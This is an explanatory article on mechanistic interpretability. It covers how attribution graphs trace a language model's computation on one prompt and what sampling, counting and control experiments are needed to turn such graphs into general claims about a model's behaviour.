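# Generalizing from single-prompt attribution graphs to claims about classes of behaviour

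## What an attribution graph shows for one prompt, and what a general claim adds

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model produced one piece of output on one prompt. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Anthropic published the method in its present form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the technique and tried it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

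The best-known findings from that work are general claims that Haiku plans the rhymes in its poems, recalls some facts in two steps, and uses an internal representation of harm to refuse harmful requests. The evidence for each starts from graphs of a few prompts. Other groups have since rebuilt the tools for open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a free software library, *circuit-tracer*. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by five research groups, reports that users of the website Neuronpedia had already made more than 7,000 graphs. Graphs are now easy to make, but it is harder to establish whether a graph of one prompt shows what the model does on other prompts. The answer depends largely on how researchers build the graph.

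### The parts of the model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special characters. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given token position partway through the stack is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

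Attention layers move information between token positions. For each position, they compute an attention pattern, a set of weights that determines how much to copy from that position and each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, passing its numbers through many simple units called neurons. Normalization steps divide the stream by a measure of its size. After the final layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

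Attribution graphs trace features instead of neurons because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. A probable cause is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the same input as the layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output using a very large set of units, only a few of which can be active at a time. These units are the features. Researchers can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature might activate on mentions of Texas, another just before the model names a capital city.

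Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, linked transcoder features into circuits by computing how much each one contributes to the next. Ameisen and colleagues later used the same approach with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A feature's activation is JumpReLU(W·x), where x is the residual stream, W is a set of learned weights, and JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The imitated MLP output at a layer is the sum of what features at that layer and all earlier layers write there. Training minimizes the squared error between the real and imitated outputs plus a penalty on feature activity.

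Cross-layer transcoders produce much shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version combined them all into features at layer 1. If the original model passes the concept along layer by layer, the shorter graph is easier to read but represents the model's computation less accurately.

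### From replacement model to graph

A replacement model is a copy of the original model with its MLP layers replaced by the trained features and its attention layers left unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is probably lower than it would be on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Small errors compound because each layer of the replacement model works on inputs that earlier layers have already distorted.

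Haiku is harder to reproduce with a transcoder. Its largest transcoder had 30 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, against 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though it used more features per token (235 on average, against 88). Nearly all the well-known findings are about Haiku, so they rest on the less accurate transcoder. Results for small open models are in a similar range. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that captured 70 to 80% of the variance.

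The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization denominators, and hold these fixed. Then, at every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, as a constant. The local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt because the added constants supply whatever the features missed. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach the answer the same way.

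The attribution graph is a map of this patched model. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features (each at a particular token position), the candidate output logits, and error nodes, which stand for the constants. Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation; they appear from nowhere and push on other nodes. Once the attention patterns and denominators are constants, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge, with weight

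A = a · w

where a is the activation of the source feature and w is the strength of the linear connection from source to target. The number w adds up every route by which the source's output can reach the target, straight along the residual stream or through the attention heads with their patterns held fixed. Hanna and colleagues stress that these edge weights are exact, where some earlier circuit methods relied on gradient-based estimates. They are exact for the patched model, that is, and only with the attention patterns and normalization taken as given.

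In an invented example, a model completes "The currency of the country containing Kyoto is" with "yen", and only three features matter. A "Kyoto" feature (activation 4) and a "Japan" feature are active at the "Kyoto" token. A "say yen" feature is active at the final token and pushes the output toward "yen".

| Target | Source | a · w | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | "Kyoto" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
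| "Japan" | token *Kyoto* | | 0.5 |
| "Japan" | error node | | 0.5 |
| "say yen" | "Japan" | 3 × 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "say yen" | "Kyoto" feature | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
| "say yen" | token *currency* | | 1.0 |
| logit of *yen* | "say yen" | 5 × 0.6 | 3.0 |
| logit of *yen* | "Japan" | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| logit of *yen* | "Kyoto" feature | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| logit of *yen* | error node | | 1.0 |

The edges into "Japan" add up to 3.0, which is its activation. Those into "say yen" add up to 5.0, well over its assumed threshold of 2.5. The strongest route runs from Kyoto to "Japan" to "say yen" to the output, and a weaker one runs directly from Kyoto to "say yen". The graph predicts that switching "Japan" off would reduce the input to "say yen" to 2.0, below the threshold, so that feature would turn off too and the logit of *yen* would fall from 5.0 to 1.4. A perturbation experiment, which changes the same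 features inside the original model, can check whether something similar happens there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so real graphs need pruning before anyone can read them. The pruning method scales the absolute sizes of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, which gives each edge a share of that node's input. It scores a node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path to the output and adding up the results. In the example, "Japan" supplies 12% of the logit's input directly. It also supplies 60% of the input to "say yen", which supplies 60% of the logit's input, so the influence of "Japan" is 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. Across all paths, 72% of the influence on the logit starts at the tokens *Kyoto* and *currency*, and 28% starts at error nodes.

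Ameisen and colleagues call the measure behind that 72% figure the replacement score, and use it to judge how much of a graph is explained. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. Draye and colleagues report scores of about 0.8 for their small open models.

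By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand. For one prompt about the initials of a fictional security group, a 95% node threshold left 236 nodes, the default left 55, and a 70% threshold left 27. So a feature missing from a published graph may have been active but fallen below the cut.

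The last step is the most subjective. Several features often do the same job on a prompt, and a researcher groups them into a supernode. When the 18-layer model writes the initials of "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researcher groups them. The grouping depends on the features' role on that prompt, which can change on another. One of the Texas features Lindsey and colleagues found responds to law and government in the state of Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to a question about the state capital but might be central to another question.

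Grouping by hand is also slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating a full graph can take a researcher one to two hours, while a language model annotated heavily pruned graphs for about five cents each. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better on automated tests of interpretability. On arithmetic prompts, the model's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Even so, automatic annotation makes it practical to examine the hundreds of graphs needed to support claims about classes of prompts.

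### Why the graph is local

Several of the ingredients above come from the one prompt, and another prompt would supply different ones.

Attention patterns are the clearest case. In the Kyoto example, the edge from "Japan" to "say yen" crosses from one token position to another, so its weight of 1.0 is a product, for example of an attention weight of 0.5 and a factor of 2.0 that is the same on every prompt. If rewording the question reduces the final token's attention to *Kyoto* to 0.1, the edge from "Japan" shrinks from 3.0 to 0.6 and the one from the "Kyoto" feature from 1.0 to 0.2. With the 1.0 from *currency*, the total is 1.8, which is below the threshold. "Say yen" disappears from the graph, although none of the model's learned weights have changed.

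The graph also does not explain why the attention pattern came out as it did, because the method holds that pattern constant. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part of the computation. In simple models, researchers know that attention heads called induction heads do this by finding the earlier spot where the current word occurred and copying whatever followed it.

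Normalization has the same effect to a lesser degree. Its denominators depend on everything else in the residual stream, so each w includes a scaling factor that depends on the prompt.

Error terms are constants too. In the invented graph, an error node adds 1.0 to the logit however the features are changed, whereas the hidden computation it stands for might well change with them. Sometimes error nodes make up much of the graph. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing malware written in scrambled spelling, and when Ameisen and colleagues traced the refusal, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not follow the refusal back to its source.

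A single graph also displays only active features by default, so it can fail to explain even its own prompt when the model's behaviour depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so do not appear in the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about a made-up Michael Batkin.

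Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which stands in for a complicated function near one point, as a straight line can for a curve it touches. The approximation matches the function at and near that point but becomes less accurate further away. They measured this divergence by making the same small change inside the 18-layer model and inside its local replacement. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

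Their stated ambition for the field is a circuit whose units and connections mean the same thing on every input, but they concede that their own work offers only a "locally valid attribution graph". They also studied global weights, which are connection strengths between features that are meant to hold across prompts, and found most of them hard to interpret. The joint review makes the same point by calling graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model computes x + y. The review leaves merging graphs from many prompts to future work.

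Better transcoders would not remove this limit, because it comes from holding the nonlinear parts fixed. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from raw MLP neurons, without transcoders, but still replaces the nonlinear operations with constants taken from a single input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles images as well as text, and that model also becomes linear only around the given input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) states that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original "but only on the given input".

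### Three kinds of claim

The evidence for any claim about a class of prompts therefore has to come from outside any one graph, and how much is needed depends on the claim.

An existence claim is a claim that a mechanism operates on at least one prompt. A graph can suggest such a claim, and a perturbation experiment on the original model can confirm it if the result matches the graph's prediction. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Given the supporting experiments, it is sound to claim that Haiku goes through Texas on at least one prompt. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and describe them as a biased sample, drawn from the roughly one in four prompts where the method gave them satisfying insight. They suspect that similar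 mechanisms operate more widely but say they cannot guarantee it.

The paper's summary of the same results is less careful. It states that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" in its head. "Routinely" is a claim about frequency, and the case studies do not include a count to support it. The claim may well be true, but a reader who remembers the summary and forgets the caveat will believe something that the paper's evidence does not establish.

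A frequency claim is that the mechanism operates on a stated share of some class of prompts. To support it, researchers have to define the class, choose prompts from it without regard to how their graphs turn out, decide in advance what counts as finding the mechanism, and include the failures in the total.

Patel and colleagues come close to this for two-step recall, though in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, rather than Haiku. They wrote 100 questions of the Dallas type, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. Their automatic pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. They checked the other three by hand and found that the pipeline had missed the features in two, while the third pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the intermediate supernode lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the supernode's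 activation raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

That is a much better basis for a word like "routinely", but it has limits. The 97% is the share of graphs in which the intermediate step appears, and it does not measure how much that step contributes to the answer compared with a shortcut. The class also covers only capital cities. The one real failure came after severe pruning that kept only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so the features may have been active in the full graph.

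A common-mechanism claim, that one mechanism produces the behaviour throughout the class, is stronger still. A high count does not establish this, because a hundred graphs can each contain "an intermediate step" while the features and connections that implement it differ from graph to graph. Anyone making the claim has to specify the level at which the mechanism is the same (identical features, or only features playing the same role) and look for parts of the class where it does not contribute to the behaviour.

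Hanna and Ameisen give a good example of why that search is worthwhile. They tested whether Alibaba's Qwen-3 models plan a noun before choosing the article in front of it, as in "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an". They picked out planning features by a fixed rule instead of by eye, counting a feature if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts.

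Setting those features to zero hurt performance on the "an" examples and did almost nothing on the "a" examples. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the "an" examples that the models had got wrong, and again barely changed the "a" ones. This is probably because "a" is the usual article, which the models produce whether or not they have planned a noun. So the claim that Qwen-3 chooses its article by planning the noun holds for the smaller part of the class, but planning seems to have little effect on the larger part, where the output is just as correct. A researcher who had traced only the accountant prompt could not have known this. In the parallel Spanish experiment, with "el" and "la", the interventions mostly had little effect, apparently because few planning features were active on those prompts.

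Pooling several graphs can help show what they share, but the result depends partly on the pooling rule. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) varies the phrasing of a fixed fact, gives each feature one score per phrasing and combines the scores with a power mean. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. With an exponent of ½, the first feature ranks higher (1 to 0.25), which suits a search for a common mechanism. With an exponent of 2, the second ranks higher (2 to 1), which suits a search for the strongest single instance. The method also discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This reduces noise but will tend to make the model's behaviour look more uniform across the prompts than it was.

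Two prompts can share a mechanism even when their graphs show no shared features, because transcoders often split one concept over several narrow features, and the same computation can then run through different features on each prompt. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalization they detect as only a lower bound. A transfer test avoids matching features one by one. It checks whether the circuit found on one set of prompts reproduces the model's behaviour on another set, which a collection of similar graphs cannot show.

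## Choosing which prompts to trace and counting those that failed

Researchers seldom choose the prompts they trace at random. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method partly on short prompts they wrote to exercise basic abilities, such as naming Michael Jordan's sport, continuing the sequence 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 or giving the opposite of "hot". Lindsey and colleagues then tried many behaviours on Haiku and wrote up the prompts whose graphs they learned something from. They call these examples "success cases" and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, a rough figure that they say is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure also depends on what they found satisfying, and another team might judge that differently.

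This is a sensible way to look for mechanisms, but a general claim also needs to account for the other three quarters of the prompts, which probably differ from the successful ones in ways that matter.

### Where tracing fails

Many of the failures come from attention, as with the induction in the Aunt Sally passage and with multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph traces the answer mainly to a feature that activates on tokens following "(b)". It does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that step seems to have affected the answer by directing attention to option B, and the graph holds attention fixed.

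They then found by hand three features that seem to activate on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and perturbing these features showed that they play a crucial role. They acknowledge that much of the rest of their account is conjecture. They suspect that attention does the interesting computation on a wide variety of prompts, and they found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless".

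Researchers can sometimes find the mechanism behind such prompts by other means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, one team assembled 129 two-option questions that Haiku answered correctly. Putting a statement of harmful intent before each question reduced accuracy to 48.1%, or 62 correct answers. The team studied the attention heads directly and found that features detecting harm interact with a refusal feature to lower the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, or 120 correct answers. The feature therefore accounts for most of the lost answers, but not for the nine that were still wrong, and it does not explain why Haiku answered 62 questions correctly despite the statement of harmful intent.

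Tracing can also fail for reasons other than attention. Error nodes dominate the graph when the text is unlike the transcoder's training data, as with the malware request in scrambled spelling. Other graphs leave out a key part of the explanation because the behaviour depends on features that stayed inactive. Some are too big to interpret. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and longer prompts produce larger graphs.

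The quarter of prompts with readable graphs therefore probably leans toward short, ordinary prompts on which active MLP features do most of the computation. Mechanisms that run through attention, or that work by keeping features switched off, will be rare in any collection of good graphs, even if they are common in the model.

### What the failures do to a frequency claim

Suppose a team wants to know what share f of a class of prompts uses some mechanism. A share s of the prompts gives readable graphs, and a share p of those graphs shows the mechanism. Let q be the share of the unreadable prompts on which the model uses it too. Then

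f = s·p + (1 − s)·q

The team can measure s and p but can't learn q from the graphs, and q could be anything from 0 to 1. So f lies between s·p and s·p + (1 − s). With s = 0.25 and p = 0.8, f is between 20% and 95%.

| Readable share s | Share p of readable graphs showing the mechanism | Lowest possible f | Highest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 25% | 100% |
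| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 72% | 82% |

The two limits are 1 − s apart, whatever p is. Tracing more prompts narrows this gap only if a larger share of them yield readable graphs. When s is 0.25, researchers cannot conclude that the mechanism operates on most of the class, even if they find it in every readable graph. If they find it in none, they still cannot conclude that it operates on only a minority, since f could be 75%.

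Setting q equal to p, which puts f at 80%, assumes that the unreadable prompts resemble the readable ones. That may be reasonable if graphs fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, for example because a prompt names an obscure town for which the transcoder has no feature. It is a poor assumption when the failures are due to attention, because the model may well be computing the answer in some other way on those prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems, and could not tell whether the transcoder lacked the features in the other cases or Haiku does not always plan.

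The value of p can also mislead. If researchers call a graph readable only when they can see a tidy mechanism in it, p will be close to 1 whatever the model does.

The quarter is an average over everything Lindsey and colleagues tried, and s can be much higher for a narrow class. For example, Patel and colleagues' pipeline found an intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs for capital-city questions. Even if the other three count as unknown, the step is present on 97% to 100% of those questions. The range is tight because they chose a kind of question on which tracing works well.

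### How little a few successes rule out

Now suppose that every graph is readable, and that n prompts drawn at random from the class all show the mechanism. If the mechanism is in fact absent from a share x of the class, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of x at which that chance falls to 5%:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of three prompts fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. That limit falls to 26% with ten prompts and 11% with 25. Getting it below 5% takes 59 prompts without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Patel and colleagues had one real failure in 100 prompts, so by the same reasoning the failure rate among questions like theirs could be as high as 4.7%.

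Both kinds of doubt widen the range of possible values for f. If a team draws 100 prompts at random, gets 25 readable graphs and sees the mechanism in all 25, the failure rate among readable prompts could still be 11%. The lower limit on f is then about 0.25 × 0.89, or 22%, and the upper limit is still 100%.

Even the weak limits above assume that prompts are drawn at random, so they do not apply to hand-picked examples. Suppose a model uses some mechanism on only 20% of a class. Three prompts drawn at random would all show it less than 1% of the time. But a researcher who traces twelve random prompts and publishes only the successes will have at least three 44% of the time. A reader who sees three graphs that show the mechanism cannot tell whether the researcher traced three prompts or twelve unless the researcher reports the number.

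### Choices made after the graph exists

Grouping features into supernodes, like choosing the prompt, can favour a particular explanation. Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever aspect is "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism", so the mechanism they have in mind influences the groups. Their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Including it is defensible, because the feature was active on the prompt and shared the relevant aspect, but a reader would not guess this from the group's label. They did not measure how coherent their groups are, and left readers to judge. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also relies on judgement at this step, because human experts derive the final circuit from each prompt's graph.

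Researchers also decide what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues drop parts they call "boring", such as features that register only that a prompt is about mathematics, and they deliberately do not measure how much of the output the remaining diagram explains. This makes diagrams much easier to follow but hides how much of the answer came by other routes, and Lindsey and colleagues found several different routes on almost every prompt they investigated. For the published Haiku graphs, they added a pruning step that kept the key nodes they had tagged. A node's presence in one of these graphs therefore does not prove that it was influential enough to survive pruning on its own.

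Perturbation experiments add two more choices, the layer and the strength. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter has to decide where to stop applying the change. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a range of stopping points and reported the one with the largest effect. They describe their choice of strength as "somewhat ad-hoc". In the experiment on the initials of "National Digital Analytics Group", reversing the sign of the group that promotes an "A" in the second position had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a larger one. They reasonably explain that this group contains one feature, while the group for "D" contains six. Still, a negative result is hard to get if the experimenter can keep raising the strength until the output changes.

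Reporting the best layer creates a similar problem. Suppose that perturbing unrelated features would produce a convincing effect at any given layer 5% of the time. If 17 layers behaved independently, at least one would look convincing 58% of the time. Real layers are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but a fair comparison would run the same search over layers and strengths on randomly chosen groups of features.

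A behaviour may also have more than one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Language models are much larger, so the result may not carry over in the same form, but it suggests that a good fit to the behaviour is not enough to justify reporting one circuit and ignoring the rest.

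### Safeguards

Random sampling deals with the choice of prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues used it to evaluate their method. They drew 260 short passages at random from a public text collection, excluding trivial predictions, and scored the graphs for all of them. In a separate check on 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that graphs usually point to real interactions between features, but neither check measured how often a particular mechanism operates.

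The same approach would work for a claim about a class. Researchers would define the class, draw prompts from it, trace them all, and publish the number of unreadable graphs next to the number of successes. Readers could then work out the limits on f.

Lindsey and colleagues took two precautions against fooling themselves. They fixed their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the results of perturbations. If they had been free to rename a group after seeing what happened when they suppressed it, they could have made almost any result agree with the graph. They also tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case study, which guards against choosing cases by whether the experiments came out well. Neither precaution affects the earlier step, in which they set aside the prompts with uninformative graphs.

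They did not formally preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison. A registered plan would state in advance what counts as finding the mechanism, how to group features, and which layers and strengths to use. It could include a criterion like Hanna and Ameisen's rule for picking out planning features in Qwen-3, which anyone can apply without looking at the graph first. A team could also develop its explanation on half of its prompts and count how many of the other half fit it, which takes little extra work if the tracing is automatic.

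Exploratory research doesn't need this much discipline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating interpretability findings as statistical estimates, exempts such work because it is meant to generate hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their graphs as a source of hypotheses. The stricter standard applies once someone uses the results to make claims about what a model generally does.

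### Running the method on a random network

The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

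The equivalent check for AI is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal activations. The probes were used to tell positive film reviews from negative ones based on the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. When a probe fails this test, its accuracy is poor evidence that the model learned to compute anything at that layer. The layer may still contain the information, since much of it may already be present in the token embeddings.

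To compute a p-value, researchers run the method on the real network and on B random ones, count the random networks that score at least as well as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this good if the method were detecting nothing that training put in the network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, just below the conventional 5% threshold.

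Features need such a control too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores fail to separate trained transformers from random ones. Sensible-looking labels in a graph are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the method has captured something the model learned.

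The full version of the test takes a lot of compute for attribution graphs because each random network needs its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Twenty random copies would take about 4,200 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, with 5 million features, they estimate 3,844 hours per transcoder, which comes to nearly 77,000 hours for twenty.

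Controls that take less work can catch some of the same mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting one block of the network, randomly rotating the activations at the layer under study, or shuffling the labels. For a count like the 97 graphs with an intermediate step, one could also trace prompts that mention Dallas but don't involve its state. If a Texas supernode appeared in those graphs just as often, its presence in the others would be much weaker evidence that the model used Texas to reach the answer.

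### From one "Wait" to a claim about hesitation

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows how an informal generalization can arise and how researchers can then test it. The study compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The researchers trained transcoder features to capture only the difference between the two models' MLP layers. Among other things, they wanted to explain why the reasoning model repeatedly interrupts its reasoning with words like "Wait".

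They describe one graph in detail. They built a copy of the reasoning model, replacing each MLP layer with the base model's MLP layer plus their features, and gave this copy a competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concluded that the answer was 70, and then its most likely next token was "Wait". In the graph, this came mainly from hesitation output features, which directly promote words like "Wait", and template features, which are active on the prompt's formatting tokens. The answer "70" made no meaningful contribution, and there was no sign of features that check the work or express doubt.

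Hu and colleagues saw "qualitatively similar graphs" in other settings, including the middle of a chain of reasoning and a prompt with a confusing typo. From this they inferred that the two classes are broadly responsible for the model's hesitation. The inference is weak because the paper gives neither a count of the graphs nor a rule for similarity. The missing contribution from "70" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a graph that holds attention patterns fixed would not show an answer affecting the output by changing where the model attends.

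They then tested the idea without relying on reading graphs, by searching all 229,000 features using fixed criteria. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if the ten tokens it promotes most included "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 4,812 features met this condition. They counted another 811 as template features because at least 80% of each feature's strongest examples were at one consistent position in the chat formatting.

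| Change to the features | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full set of features | 5.5 |
| Hesitation output features removed | 1.5 |
| Both classes removed | 0.5 |
| Only template features present | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation output features present | 1.5 |
| Both classes present, all others absent | 8.2 |

Removing both classes also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects than changing these 5,623. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that removing features selected for promoting "wait" unsurprisingly makes the word rarer. The stronger evidence is that the two classes together produce far more hesitation than either does alone. The graph gave reason to expect this, but the selection rule did not guarantee it.

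Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks when they removed both classes, and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced accuracy. The experiments therefore support the general claim much better than the original graphs did, but the claim is still about average rates over long responses. The experiments do not show that any particular "Wait" arose the way the graph describes.

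### How many prompts the claims rest on

Counts like these are available for only a few claims, mostly about small open models.

| Claim | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful framing lowers attention to the right option | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 129 questions |
| Two classes of feature produce hesitation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | One graph described in detail, others judged similar, then feature removal on four benchmarks |
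| An intermediate step appears when recalling capitals | Gemma-2-2B | 100 graphs |
| Planning a noun affects the article before it | Qwen-3 models | 458 descriptions |

The last three rows include evidence from attribution graphs or the features behind them, while the 129-question study worked directly on attention. Every row except the one with 458 descriptions covers a single model.

Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, alongside sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In an assessment like this, a graph of a single prompt is enough to help explain why the model gave one strange response. A claim about how the model tends to behave would need the sampling and counting described above.

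Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward explaining particular incidents. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of unwanted behaviour by Claude, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Selection bias is much less of a concern in these investigations because the researchers want to explain the incident itself. But the team also wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, and a few well-chosen incidents would be a poor basis for that.

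## Perturbing the traced prompt and its variants: two-step factual recall

Researchers can test an attribution graph with perturbation experiments on the traced prompt, then repeat them with other names, wordings and relations. In the best-known case, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

### From Dallas to Austin

A person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might instead have learned from many similar sentences to go straight from the words to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Haiku's graph. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capital cities. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly activate "say Austin".

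They first inhibited each group inside the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. With "Dallas" inhibited, Haiku named the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it gave completions that were not capitals. The "Dallas" branch seems to determine the state, and the "capital" branch the kind of answer.

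They also traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph had the same shape, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding positions. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The Dallas prompt mentions neither Oakland nor California, so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer. The later layers seem to look up the capital of whichever state the features represent.

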